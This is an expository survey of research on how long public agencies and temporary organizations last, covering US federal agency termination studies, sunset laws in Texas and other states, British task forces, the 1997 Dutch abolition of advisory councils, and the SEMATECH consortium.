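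The count reached 66 in 1973 and never fell below that again. The rising half of the curve therefore depends heavily on a single period, and another change in Washington after 1973 could explain part of it, although the researchers allowed for wars and federal revenue. Lewis had found a lower risk in years when the number of agencies was growing quickly, but he measured yearly growth rather than the total, so both results can be true.

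Agencies between three and nine years old had more than three times the risk of younger or older ones, which supports the peak that Carpenter and Lewis found. Crowding mainly affected agencies whose founding president had left office, and it made no difference whether the successor was a Democrat or a Republican. This fits Lewis's view that agencies depend on their creators, but suggests that party matters less than he thought.

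### What counts as an end

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. It eliminated the Bureau of Mines, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its staff and work moved to the third agency, the Geological Survey. Everyone would count the Bureau of Mines as ended and the Geological Survey as surviving, but the Biological Service could be counted either way. A large share of agency closures are similarly ambiguous.

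Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve studies and found that researchers' definitions of termination depended on what they wanted to know. Those interested in political control count most changes that politicians make, sometimes including a new name. When the Dutch government renamed its air traffic agency in 1998 to reflect its growing international role, some of these researchers would record one organization ending and another starting. Researchers interested in organizations themselves count only real closures. They would treat the Australian Wheat Board as the same institution while it changed from a farmers' body into an international grain trader, until a scandal ended it.

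Mergers are similarly hard to classify. Some researchers count both partners as dead and the merged body as new, while others look for a dominant partner and count it as having survived.

| Bodies followed | Period | Number | Share ended | What counted as an end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations in executive departments | 1923–1973 | about 180 | 15% | The boundary around the group disappeared |
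| Agencies created from 1946 | 1946–1997 | 426 | 59% | Abolition, or a change of name, location and function together |
| New Deal organizations | 1933–2007 | 63 | 75% | Abolition, merger or split |
| Independent agencies | 1933–2011 | 142 | 52% | Abolition, absorption, merger or split |

Researchers' rules classify the National Archives differently. In 1949 it became the National Archives and Records Service, part of the General Services Administration, and gained new duties over government records. Lewis counted it as a new agency because its name, place in the government and duties had changed, while van Witteloostuijn and colleagues counted it as the same agency because it kept its head, staff and building. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues suggested in an earlier draft, *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, that Kaufman's choices may have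 been somewhat conservative and that Lewis's may have produced too many deaths.

Even the yearly rates are hard to compare. In their review, Kuipers and colleagues divide the share of bodies that ended by the length of each study, which gives 0.4 percent a year for a study of Irish agencies, 1.2 percent for Lewis and 3.1 percent for the study with the highest rate. But most of Lewis's agencies did not exist for all 52 years of his study. Dividing the closures by the total number of years the agencies existed gives the 3.9 percent above, more than three times the review's figure for the same data.

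Glor (2013) compared death rates across published studies and expected private companies to have the highest, but the American federal government had a higher average rate. That result is hard to reconcile with the belief that government agencies are immortal, but it depends on the definitions those studies used, and a government reorganizes its offices more often than a company changes its legal identity.

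Different definitions of when an organization has ended can't explain the whole gap between Kaufman's findings and those of later researchers. Boin and his colleagues used a stricter definition than Lewis and still found that three quarters of the New Deal organizations had ended. The choice of organizations matters at least as much. Kaufman's had all survived long enough to be in the departments in 1923, while the later researchers followed most of theirs from their creation.

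### What the figures tell us about temporary bodies

Most of this research leaves out the bodies that governments most often create with an end date. Lewis excluded purely advisory agencies. The set of 142 leaves out commissions for monuments and anniversaries, and committees made up only of officials who serve because of their jobs. The US government had more than a thousand advisory committees for much of this period, so the missing bodies outnumber the ones in the data.

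Of the twelve studies in the 2017 review, three tested whether advisory organizations ended sooner than other kinds. Two found that they did, and one found no difference. British researchers did much of this work. These findings don't show whether advisory bodies ended on the date in their mandates.

About one in five U.S. federal advisory committees ended each year in 1974 and 1975, roughly five times the rate among Lewis's agencies. Those years were unusual because agencies were applying the new two-year limit for the first time. Still, this rough comparison suggests that using agency data to predict how long a typical committee lasts would produce a large overestimate.

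Lewis's data include 20 agencies that were temporary by design, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation. He ran his analysis with and without them, and the figures for these agencies are calculated from the difference. By 1997, 18 of the 20 had ended. They existed for a combined 171 years, or under nine years each on average. About 10.5 percent of them ended in an average year, compared with 3.7 percent of the other agencies.

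Organizations lived longer in the other studies. Eleven New Deal organizations had a sunset clause, which limited their life from the start. They lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 years for the rest. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues note that the New Deal study found no statistical link between the clause and survival. Of the 142 independent agencies, 17 had a sunset clause. Their hazard rate was about two and a half times that of the others but, judging by the yearly records, they had existed for about 25 years on average.

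The definitions probably explain much of the difference here too. Lewis counted agencies with a single task and a limited time. Boin and colleagues later counted any agency founded with a limit, including a lifetime budget or a goal to reach, whatever happened to the limit afterwards. Congress created the Commission on Civil Rights for about two years in 1957 and still funds it. Under the later definition, it would count as an agency with a sunset clause if its first entry in the *Manual* mentioned the limit.

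None of these researchers compared the end date in a body's mandate with the date it closed. A temporary agency that closed after nine years may have finished on time, closed early or outlived its original term by seven years, and the studies count each case as one death. The figures also can't show how much an end date affects when a body closes. Governments usually set an end date when they expect the work to finish, so these bodies might have closed sooner than others even without one.

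## Compulsory expiry dates in American states, Britain and the Netherlands since 1976

In 1976 Colorado's legislature began to put end dates on permanent regulatory agencies, whose work nobody expected to end. Such laws are therefore a better test of end dates than most temporary bodies are. The Netherlands and Britain later tried other ways to make closure the normal outcome. The Dutch government ended almost all its advisory councils on one day in 1997, and in 2000 the British government accepted that a task force should normally last less than two years.

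### Lowi's argument and the first sunset laws

Theodore Lowi, an American political scientist, made the case for such laws in *The End of Liberalism* (1969). He complained that Congress wrote vague laws and left agencies to settle their meaning by bargaining with organized interests. Neither the agencies nor those groups had much reason to reopen the arrangement. Lowi proposed that every law creating an agency should lapse after five to ten years. Before renewing the law, Congress would have to review what the agency had been doing, and could then write clearer rules.

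By Lowi's standard, a review can succeed without closing an agency if the agency continues under a better law. Many supporters of sunset laws also hoped to shrink the government, so they cared more about the number of closures.

By 1982, 36 states had some version of a sunset law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. The citizens' lobbying group Common Cause counted 35 in *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) and reported that a third of them had already extended their laws to more agencies. Members of Congress introduced more than seventy sunset bills in 1975 and 1976, but Congress never passed a general sunset law for federal agencies.

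### A review in Texas

Texas adopted its sunset law in 1977 and still uses it. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) sets out the timetable for the current round, which ends with the legislative session of 2027:

1. By September 2025, each agency under review submitted a report evaluating itself against criteria in the law.
2. The commission's staff check that report, collect complaints and suggestions from the public, and publish their own recommendations. They have until January 2027.
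3. The commission holds a public hearing on each agency, then votes at a second meeting on what to recommend.
4. In February 2027 the commission reports to the legislature, which considers a bill on each agency before the session ends in June.
5. If the bill passes, the agency usually continues for twelve years, the longest period the law allows. If it fails, the agency ends, though it may take up to a year to finish its business.

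The commission has twelve members, made up of five legislators from each house and two members of the public. The staff work for the commission, so they do not depend on the agencies they review. In Colorado, by contrast, an office within the executive branch does the reviews, according to the Colorado General Assembly.

Many of the Texas criteria are versions of the need test. Reviewers identify the problem the agency was supposed to address and assess how far it has done so. They also consider whether a less restrictive method would work, whether another agency does the same job, and whether the state would lose federal money by closing the agency under review. For a board that licenses an occupation, they have to consider whether competition or private certification could protect the public instead.

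The commission can skip the review of an agency that has been inactive for two years, so the agency reaches its end date without anybody having to prove that it is useless. An advisory committee ends with the agency it advises unless a law expressly continues it. American federal agencies, by comparison, often renewed idle committees with a signature.

Texas has 134 bodies on its schedule for the next twelve years, an average of 22 in each two-year round. The law exempts some of them from abolition, namely river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution.

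Because of this exemption, only three of the twelve bodies covered in the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) could have ended. In the 2025 session, legislators continued the prison department and the information technology department. They let the bill for the Texas Lottery Commission fail after reviewers reported that its members often played a passive role in critical functions, and the agency ended on 1 September 2025.

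The lottery continued after the agency that ran it ended. In a separate law, legislators moved the lottery and the regulation of charity bingo to the Department of Licensing and Regulation and gave the lottery itself an end date in 2029. That department had been taking over new or troubled programs for decades, and its own review in 2020 and 2021 found that this had stretched its ability to take on more.

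The bill for the Texas Ethics Commission failed in the same session. The commission has no end date, so it carries on and will have another review in twelve years.

### Closures, costs and the states that gave up

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission has completed 603 reviews since 1977. According to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the state abolished 42 agencies and programs outright and merged or transferred another 54. About 7 percent of reviews led to abolition, or 16 percent counting mergers and transfers.

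With a twelve-year term, the formula for expected life, T / (1 − p), gives about 170 years if only complete closures count as endings and about 75 years if mergers and transfers count too. These figures are rough because some reviews covered bodies that could not end and some terms were shorter than twelve years. They correspond to yearly hazard rates of about 0.6 and 1.3 percent. Lewis found a rate of 3.9 percent among new federal agencies, most of which were not subject to a sunset law. State licensing boards differ from federal agencies, and legislators can also close them outside the sunset process, but the comparison gives no sign that compulsory reviews make agencies short-lived.

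The commission estimates that it has saved or raised $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar it received. At that ratio, the reviews cost the state about $65 million over forty years, or about $1.6 million a year, not including the time agencies' staff spend on self-evaluations.

The savings are the commission's own estimates, and in the latest round they had little to do with closing agencies. The commission expects the 2025 changes to save about $135 million over five years. Its staff attribute more than $147 million in savings to one requirement, that prisons place inmates in rehabilitation programs faster, so the other changes together cost more than they save. Most of the projected savings will disappear if the prisons miss their target.

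Other states found the reviews harder to sustain. In the early years, Alabama's legislature took on more reviews than it could seriously carry out. South Dakota suspended its law in 1979, according to the *Summary of Sunset Legislation* in The Book of the States, a reference work on state government. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University compared the states using a 2009 survey. By then, Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Carolina, South Carolina and Wyoming had repealed their laws, and Rhode Island's was inactive. Kansas, South Dakota and Vermont held reviews only irregularly.

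The workload probably explains some of these decisions. Texas spreads its reviews over twelve years and employs staff to do them. A legislature with few staff and a short session that has to review dozens of small boards must either neglect other business or renew the boards with little scrutiny. Legislators who hoped to cut government also saw few closures. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes the research on the laws' effectiveness as mixed and reports that enthusiasm for the laws had faded by the 1990s.

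### British task forces and the two-year rule

After Labour won the British general election of May 1997, ministers set up many task forces and review groups to advise on policy. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official body that advises on ethics in government, was worried mainly about how ministers chose the members. Its first report, in 1995, had led to rules for filling posts on public bodies openly and on merit. Task forces were exempt because they were supposed to be temporary, so a task force that never closed would leave a minister's chosen advisers in place indefinitely.

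Nobody agreed on how many there were. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Reinforcing Standards* (2000) brought together most of these counts:

| Date | Who counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | Government | 37 task forces and 113 review groups |
| July 1998 | Government | 26 task forces and 92 review groups |
| April 1999 | Government | 148 task forces and review groups |
| July 1999 | Sir Richard Wilson, head of the civil service | around 30 task forces |
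| August 1999 | The *Daily Mail* newspaper | 110 task forces |
| November 1999 | Government | 33 task forces, after 11 had closed |
| November 1999 | The academic study *Ruling by Task Force* | 295 task forces |
| April 2000 | Government | 19, not counting those with standing status |

Most of the disagreement was about definitions. The committee observed that people used the title "task force" at random, so what one person called a task force another called a review. American officials had the same problem before 1972.

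The committee took its limit from Sir Leonard Peach, who had recently been the Commissioner for Public Appointments. He told members of Parliament in October 1998 that he had become concerned that task forces had no time limit. He thought that one or two years was legitimate, but that the government should then either disband a task force or make it a regular public body.

The committee recommended that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, define a task force as a group with significant outside membership and a life of no more than two years, then find out how many existed and how old they were. If a task force had lasted more than two years, the Cabinet Office and the department that created it should decide whether to disband it or reclassify it as an advisory non-departmental public body, a standing body to which ministers must appoint members openly.

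The UK Government (2000) accepted these recommendations with two changes. A task force would "normally" last less than two years, which allowed exceptions. The Cabinet Office would also first ask whether an older task force should become a standing body, and would consider whether it was still needed only if the answer was no. Departments that wanted to keep their advisers therefore had a direct route to making them permanent.

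Some task forces had already become standing bodies before there was a rule. Peach thought about six had done so, and he saw nothing wrong with it, since members had put a lot of work into them and the change could bring competition for their posts. A minister told Parliament that such conversions suited cases where the government still needed a body's advice after its original term (Hansard, 2003). He gave three examples, but corrected this the next month by withdrawing one of them, the Better Regulation Task Force (Hansard, 2003). The government had already described that body in 2000 as having a longer-term remit and standing status, despite its name.

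Other task forces ended and left work to successors. The government told the House of Lords that two executive public bodies, one of them the Youth Justice Board, were carrying out recommendations from two task forces that had closed (Hansard, 2000). Good advice from a temporary body ought to lead to this, because the people who study a problem need not run the resulting service. Because other bodies took on the work, closing those task forces did not reduce the number of public bodies.

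In a House of Lords debate, one member wanted task forces reclassified after one year rather than two (Hansard, 2000). The speaker credited Sir Christopher Foster with inventing the task force and said he had in mind problems that would take two to six months of hard work.

Britain did not end up with more standing advisory bodies under the rule. The UK Government counted 422 advisory public bodies at the end of March 2003, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, reports that the number fell by well over 90 percent between 1979 and 2020. But the institute warns that the government has reduced its count of public bodies partly by moving some into categories it does not have to report, so fewer standing advisory bodies may not mean fewer advisers.

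The two-year limit mainly affected appointments. When a group reached the limit, its department could close it or open its seats to competition, but neither happened automatically. Ministers' self-interest explains why groups outlived the limit better than habit does, because ministers could choose their own advisers for as long as a group counted as temporary.

### The Dutch abolition of 1997

The number of Dutch advisory councils had grown strongly since the 1960s, and by 1995 the national government had 119 external advisory councils. It proposed to abolish them together, rather than judge each one separately, and then build a smaller system. The *Herzieningswet adviesstelsel* (Staatsblad, 1996), a law of 3 July 1996, abolished the existing system except for two councils. The abolition took effect on 1 January 1997, the same day as a framework law with common rules for every new council.

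Under the plan in the Dutch lower house's paper *Aanpassingswet herziening adviesstelsel*, councils that did more than give advice kept their other duties and lost only their role as policy advisers. Amendments to the abolition bill, also in the house's papers, listed councils by name to make clear which would close and which would only stop advising.

The Dutch government wanted a simpler and more transparent system, closer political direction of the councils, and a separation of advice from consultation with interested groups. It repeated these aims in a 2001 letter to the Tweede Kamer. Ministers had often used the same councils for both advice and consultation, so it could be hard to tell whether a recommendation reflected expert opinion or a bargain among the members. Abolishing the councils together also removed the seats that interest groups held on them.

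The government favoured a single abolition date, arguing in its memorandum to the Tweede Kamer that long uncertainty would harm the councils' work in their last months. It had hoped parliament would finish its debates in the autumn of 1995. The law did not come until July 1996, but the abolition date stayed the same.

In the papers of the Tweede Kamer, Christian Democrat members, then in opposition, asked how realistic it was to have the new councils ready in time, and the government answered that the old councils would end on 1 January 1997 whatever happened. If a new council was late, a minister with an urgent question could create a special council to answer it, as an emergency solution.

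This was a strong commitment, because if each old council had stayed until its replacement was ready, its members and their allies in the ministry would have had a reason to delay the replacement. But the emergency solution also gave ministers a quick way to get advice without a standing council, and they could keep using it after the emergency.

The new system had fewer than thirty standing councils, at most a quarter of the old number. The drop is not a measure of how many subjects lost their advisers, since one new council could cover the work of several old ones. But ministers asked for far fewer councils once they had to make a case for each, which suggests that many of the old ones had continued because nobody had to justify them.

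In a January 2002 debate on the evaluation of the framework law, the Labour member Peter Rehwinkel said that the number of standing councils had fallen sharply but that ministers were setting up more and more temporary councils, especially one-off ones. He concluded that the government had achieved only part of what it wanted (Tweede Kamer, *Doeltreffendheid en effecten van de Kaderwet adviescolleges*, 2002).

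Rehwinkel and the minister in the debate both belonged to the party leading the government, so his criticism was not simply an opposition attack. But the trend he described, growth in one-off committees, is a problem only if those committees stay on or if ministers use them to avoid the common rules. A committee that answers one question and closes is what a temporary body should be. Defenders of the reform held that it had largely met its aims.

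In a progress report to the Tweede Kamer before the abolition, the government proposed a "light" inventory of temporary and ad hoc councils. Without one, a ministry could have replaced a visible council with several committees that nobody counted.

### Burden of proof, reviewers and successors

All three governments tried to make somebody justify a body's continued existence, but they put the burden on different people.

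| | Who has to act to keep a body | Who examines it | What followed closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Its supporters, who must pass a bill before the end date | A commission of legislators with its own staff | Mergers and transfers in 54 of 96 cases |
| Britain | The department that created it, once it is over two years old | The Cabinet Office with that department | Standing bodies in some cases |
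| The Netherlands | Ministers, who must seek a new law for a standing council | Ministers and parliament, while they designed the new system | A smaller set of standing councils, and more temporary and one-off ones |

On paper, Texas makes it hardest to keep an agency, because a majority in either house can end one by not passing the bill to continue it, and the governor can veto that bill. In practice, an agency's survival depends on whether legislators could tolerate its loss. The prison department had an end date in 2025, but no legislature was going to leave the state's prisons with no one to run them. For an agency like that, the date mainly gives legislators a chance to change its rules. They can let an agency end if the state can do without it or if another office can take over its work.

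Who does the review matters as much as the default. The Texas staff have no stake in an agency's survival and have more than a year to study it. In Britain, the department that had picked a task force's members helped decide its future. The Dutch abolition avoided separate reviews in which each council could argue for its survival, but it closed useful councils along with useless ones. It also happened only once, so it put no pressure on councils that later outlived their purpose.

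Some policy scholars have argued that ending old programs makes room for new ideas. Daniels (1994) noted that the evidence consisted of anecdotes and case studies, and that nobody had tested the claim with quantitative comparisons. Replacing a body does not prove the claim, because the new body may do the same work as the old one, as when Texas put its existing lottery under a new regulator.

### Lobbying during reviews

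The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, objects that the sunset process has helped special interests enlarge government. Legislators have to pass a bill to keep an agency, and because they dare not reject that bill, an industry may be able to add a clause that could never pass separately. The foundation wants to repeal the parts of the law that it calls the "must pass" provision and have the commission concentrate on abolishing agencies.

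This would remove the opportunity, but also the pressure. An agency whose bill failed would presumably continue, as the Texas Ethics Commission did in 2025.

Texas bars lobbyists and people regulated by an agency under review from serving as the two public members of its commission. During the legislative session, the staff must tell commission members about any amendment that would change the commission's recommendations. Public comments are confidential until the staff publish their report, which protects a license holder who complains about the board that can punish him. But confidentiality also hides what a trade association asked for while the staff were forming their views.

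Defenders reply that interest groups influence agencies all the time, usually with less publicity than at a sunset hearing. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* adds that review helps legislators bargain with the executive branch, because the end date makes their threat to close an agency credible. Lowi similarly hoped that a deadline would bring elected politicians back into arrangements between agencies and their clients.

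They also argue that reviews improve the agencies that survive. Texas legislators have adopted 80 percent of the commission's statutory recommendations since 2001. In the two sessions before 2025, they eliminated 68 types of license, registration and permit, covering more than 100,000 businesses and people in low-risk work such as training guard dogs. A count of closures would not include these changes to what agencies do.

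The review of the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission in 2018 and 2019 gives some support to both sides. The state's alcohol laws had hardly changed since 1935. After the review, legislators cut the number of licenses and permits from 75 to 36 and simplified the rules on beer and ale. They also lowered state taxes on malt drinks and let small brewpubs sell beer to take away. The industry had reason to welcome both changes. The commission reports that officials and interested parties praised the result, but their praise does not establish whether drinkers and taxpayers gained as much as brewers.

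## Research on temporary organizations and projects, 1964 to 2025

Everyone who joins a theatre company formed to stage one play knows it will break up after the last performance, whereas the staff of licensing boards and prison departments given end dates by sunset laws expected to carry on. Researchers have studied temporary organizations like the theatre company since the 1960s, and most now treat the expected ending as their defining feature. Their theory explains fairly well why a film crew disbands on schedule, but less well why an American research project with a five-year plan was still open after twenty-five years.

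### From temporary systems to temporary organizations

In *Temporary organizations*, Janowicz, Bakker and Kenis (2008) trace the subject to Matthew Miles, who wrote about temporary systems in education in 1964. Miles thought that limits on time, goals, people and space, along with some protection from outside pressure, helped people work vigorously. In 1969, Warren Bennis predicted that future organizations would be rapidly changing temporary systems in which relative strangers worked together.

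In 1976 Goodman and Goodman, who took their examples from the theatre, defined a temporary system as people with diverse skills who work together on a complex task for a limited period. For example, the director, actors and lighting designer of a play may never have met, none of them can do the others' jobs, and the theatre has already sold tickets for the opening night. Goodman and Goodman also pointed out that success depends heavily on how the outside world reacts, so a company can open and close on schedule and still fail.

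Few researchers studied temporary organizations before 1995, when the *Scandinavian Journal of Management* published a special issue on them. By 2008 there were many definitions, which stressed the complexity of the task, the team members' unfamiliarity with one another, or the legal form. Janowicz and colleagues argued that only temporariness is unique to these organizations, since a permanent hospital can also have complex tasks and specialists who barely know each other. But researchers also disagreed about whether temporariness meant a short life, a limited life, or members' awareness of the approaching end.

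### Time, task, team and transition

The best-known theory appeared in the 1995 special issue. In *A theory of the temporary organization*, Lundin and Söderholm (1995) objected that mainstream organization theory assumes organizations are or should be permanent. They suspected that the idea of the firm as eternal arrived with industrialism. Their alternative has four concepts, each with a counterpart in a permanent firm.

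| Concept | In a temporary organization | In a permanent firm |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Runs in one direction towards a known end | Repeats in budget years; the aim is survival |
| Task | One job, or very few, which justifies the organization | Goals such as profit or growth, which nobody ever finishes |
| Team | People who come together for the task and also belong elsewhere | A standing set of positions that people fill and leave |
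| Transition | A real difference between "before" and "after" | Continuous production and gradual development |

A firm that misses its sales target one year can try again the next, but a project team has a fixed amount of time, and every delay uses some of it. A project's task may be unique, like building the first bridge across a strait, or repetitive, like building the tenth house on an estate. People on a repetitive task already know what to do and how to tell when they have finished, while people on a unique task have to work out both.

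A firm can rely on habit and regular pay to keep its staff working, but a temporary team has to win its members' commitment quickly and persuade outsiders that it deserves money and cooperation. The concept of transition covers both the change a team makes and its members' ideas about what should change. If half of a team thinks it is repairing a bridge and the other half thinks it is replacing it, they will disagree about when the work is finished.

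Lundin and Söderholm put action at the center of their theory. Much of the theory of the firm concerns how managers make decisions, and a firm can take a long time to decide because it expects to exist next year. People create a temporary organization to get something done by a deadline. The theory also describes four stages that a temporary organization goes through.

### A film from first contract to last payment

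Suppose a producer founds a company in January to make one film and promises to deliver it to a distributor by 30 November.

1. She starts before everything is certain. She has half the money and a verbal promise from the lead actor, and she uses each to secure the other. Lundin and Söderholm call this stage action-based entrepreneurialism.
2. She divides the film into thirty shooting days, a set to build, a score to record and so on, and finds somebody to commit to each part. They call this fragmentation for commitment-building.
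3. The crew shoots on an island, and the producer refuses any further changes to the script, including the ones her investors suggest. This is planned isolation, which protects the work from disturbance.
4. The crew finishes shooting in August, the editor delivers the film in November, and the members leave. This is institutionalized termination. Everyone expected this ending from the first day, and nobody has to decide on it in November.

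The last stage is also the time to pass on what people have learned. If a film's sound recordist found a way to keep wind noise out of recordings made in a lighthouse, someone has to tell the next film's crew, because the company that paid for the discovery will soon have no staff.

Expectation alone would not end the company. The film is a deliverable that an outsider can recognize, and the distributor will not make the final payment until it arrives. The producer could keep re-editing, but only at her own expense.

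The crew's contracts also expire on their own, because each of the forty members has signed for a set number of weeks. Continuing means finding new money and persuading all of them to sign again, whereas a cabinet secretary can extend a committee of that size with one signature.

Most of the crew also have commitments elsewhere. The camera operator starts on a television series in September and will lose that job if she stays on the island. Her next employer will probably ask the producer whether she was reliable. Somebody with no next job has a reason to welcome two more weeks of shooting. Employees of a permanent organization usually expect their next job to be with the same organization.

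These arrangements don't guarantee an exact date. Bad weather could push the shoot into September. The company may also remain on the commercial register for years, without staff or offices, to hold the rights and collect income. It would still exist by the date test, but nobody would say the film crew had outlived its task.

### Permanent hosts

Most projects are less separate from other organizations than this film company. Lundin and Söderholm's theory pays most attention to what happens inside a temporary organization, and later researchers looked more at its surroundings. In his review of the research, *Taking Stock of Temporary Organizational Forms*, Bakker (2010) kept time, team and task but replaced transition with context. Jacobsson, Burström and Wilson (2013), in *The role of transition in temporary organizations*, kept transition but treated the temporary organization as a transitory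 unit inside a permanent one. Lundin and Söderholm reconsidered their theory the same year in *Temporary organizations and end states*, whose subtitle describes a theory as "a child of its time".

Bakker and colleagues sort organizations by whether the structure is temporary and whether the staff are. A company that exists for one film and hires everyone for it is temporary in both respects. A carmaker's project to design a new engine has a temporary structure but permanent employees, who return to their departments afterward. A permanent company that relies on contract workers has a permanent structure but temporary staff, and an ordinary government department is permanent in both respects.

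Many public task forces resemble the carmaker's project. Their members are civil servants or outside experts with jobs to return to, and an existing ministry lends them a room and a secretary. This should make them easy to close, since nobody loses their livelihood. Emergency services routinely close temporary organizations in this way. Michael Grothe-Hammer and three other researchers observed emergency operations in Düsseldorf, mostly under the city's fire department. According to RPTU's *New publication in the International Journal of Project Management*, they found that stable structures form even within temporary responses, as routines and improvisation combine. When an emergency is over, the routines remain in the fire department and the crews can go back to their stations.

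But a host can also make it easy to continue. The film company had no one to pay its bills after November, while an advisory committee's host agency has a budget every year and can easily cover a small committee. The members have other jobs to return to, but they can also keep those jobs and stay on the committee indefinitely, because attending a few meetings a year takes little of their time. Whether a host helps a temporary body end therefore depends on whether the host has to find new money or people to keep it going.

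### SEMATECH, 1987 to 1997 and after

The best-known case of a project that became permanent comes from the American chip industry. In the mid-1980s Japanese manufacturers were overtaking American ones. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later described the gap at a symposium, and his account appears in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*. He said Japanese factories got 98 percent of their wafers through the production line, against 80 to 90 percent in American factories, and processed two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment.

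In 1987 a Defense Department advisory task force warned that American forces might come to depend on foreign chips, and recommended a consortium of industry and government to improve manufacturing. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Motorola, founded SEMATECH that year, and Congress voted to match their contributions. *Organizing R&D Consortia for Path Creation and Extension* (Sydow, Windeler and colleagues, 2012) puts the founders' share of American chip-making capacity at about 85 percent, and notes that companies typically dissolve a research consortium once it has achieved its objective.

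The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) described SEMATECH's objective as global leadership in semiconductor manufacturing technology by 1993, on a budget of roughly $200 million a year. Moore said the planners expected the program to last five years.

At first, SEMATECH's members disagreed about whether they were there to receive the next generation of technology or to do joint research on manufacturing, and the consortium spent heavily on production lines that achieved little. It then turned to helping the small American companies that made chip-making equipment. It invested $75 million in one of them, GCA, which made the machines that print circuits onto wafers, but GCA closed anyway, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

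By 1992 American chip makers had passed the Japanese in world market share. In its final report to the Defense Department, SEMATECH (1997) acknowledged that it "might have declared victory and ceased operations". Instead its board added chip design, testing, materials and packaging to its work, a change reflected in the mission statements in the same report.

| Board's statement | Mission, in brief | Could the members finish it? |
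|---|---|---|
| August 1987 | Give American industry the capability for world leadership in manufacturing | Yes |
| August 1991 | Change technology and suppliers so that American companies have a continuing capability to be world-class | Doubtful |
| February 1993 | Solve the problems that stand in the way of keeping the United States number one | No |
| February 1996 | Create shared competitive advantage for the members | No |

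The word "continuing" appeared in 1991, a year before the industry reached the original goal. Market share can show whether a country has taken the lead, but keeping the lead has no end point. The last statement also no longer mentions the United States, which was the reason for public funding.

In July 1994 the board voted to do without federal money. The last federal payment, $50 million, came late in the 1996 fiscal year. By then the government had contributed $848 million and the members $863 million. Five years at the original rate of about $100 million a year would have cost the government about $500 million. Moore said the industry's decision surprised people in Washington, where programs seemed to continue on their own.

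SEMATECH itself continued. It admitted companies from other countries and became International SEMATECH in 1998, according to SHMJ, a Japanese museum of semiconductor history. *SEMATECH Celebrates 25 Years*, in the trade magazine gasworld, describes how a "five-year experiment" became a worldwide collaboration. A research college in Albany, New York, eventually absorbed SEMATECH.

### Why SEMATECH stayed open

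Müller-Seitz and Sydow (2011), in *Terminating Institutionalized Termination*, studied the history of the SEMATECH consortium from 1980 to 1995 to find out how it had avoided termination. They concluded that self-reinforcing processes had made it stable after it reached its first objective, and they explained these processes with the theory of path dependence.

In that theory, an early event starts a self-reinforcing process that becomes hard to leave. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned it because the typewriters had it, manufacturers kept making it because typists knew it, and by the time anyone offered another layout, too many people had invested in the old one. Similarly, a consortium can grow harder to replace each time its members use it.

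Moore's account of SEMATECH contains plausible examples of this. Before 1987 companies rarely talked about their research, partly from fear of antitrust law. Once a new law allowed them to talk within SEMATECH, they discovered they were working on much the same problems and could stop duplicating one another's work. The more they planned around these discussions, the more each would have lost by leaving. SEMATECH also helped write an industry-wide plan, the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which forecast technical needs fifteen years ahead. Equipment makers could use the forecasts to decide what to develop, and the forecasts then needed updating.

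Path dependence doesn't mean the members were trapped or the consortium was useless. Some American companies dropped out. Those that stayed paid the full cost after the federal money ended, which the economist Kenneth Flamm, at the same symposium, called the best test of whether they found it worthwhile. There was also new work that no company could sensibly do alone. When the industry moved to larger, 300-millimeter wafers, all the chip makers had to switch at about the same time, because equipment makers could not afford to develop new machines in two sizes. Sydow, Windeler and colleagues, who interviewed 68 people in the industry between 2003 and 2010, found that companies used consortia to deliberately steer the development of chip-making technology rather than continuing along an old path.

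The case for the federal contribution after 1992 is weaker. The federal money was due to expire at the end of that year, and Reason's *Dram Scam* (1992) reported that supporters wanted to extend it for another five years. It argued that SEMATECH's record should be a warning. Moore gave the slow start as the reason for the extension. But the industry had regained its lead by 1992 despite this, and since the members could later pay for everything themselves, they might have been able to do so earlier.

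SEMATECH argued in its defense that the government had received more than $34.7 billion in taxes from the member companies in return for its $848 million. This proves little, since Intel and IBM would have paid a great deal of tax without a consortium. Moore thought SEMATECH was one of many factors in the recovery. Flamm knew of only one significant statistical study of its effects, and he considered it flawed.

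Interest and need explain this case better than habit does. The board discussed the consortium's purpose several times, and the members' money was at stake each time. The government's part, which Congress had to vote for, ended about four years later than planned. The private part had no such limit, and the companies that could have closed it were the ones that benefited from it.

### Project plasticity

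SEMATECH reported in 1997 that its mission statement had evolved but that it had "remained focused on its objective". Outsiders could reasonably see a different organization, with new tasks and a new kind of customer. In *The theory of temporary organization three decades later* (2025), Jörg Sydow, Lundin and two colleagues observe that people have often cited the four concepts of 1995 but seldom criticized or developed them. They add a concept that fits the SEMATECH case, "project plasticity", which is the ability of a project to change substantially and yet remain the same project in the eyes of those involved.

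Plasticity affects time, task, team and transition, so the researchers didn't make it a fifth concept alongside them. A company might set out to build a six-storey hospital by 2028. The client then adds a floor, the architect leaves, a new contractor takes over the concrete, and the date moves to 2030. Every element has changed, yet everybody on the site would say they are still working on the hospital. The researchers describe a tension between stability and change. If a project can't change, its members may deliver something that nobody wants anymore, but if it changes freely, they no longer know what they agreed to do. The researchers' one example, a construction project involving several organizations, can show that the tension exists, but not how often it lengthens projects.

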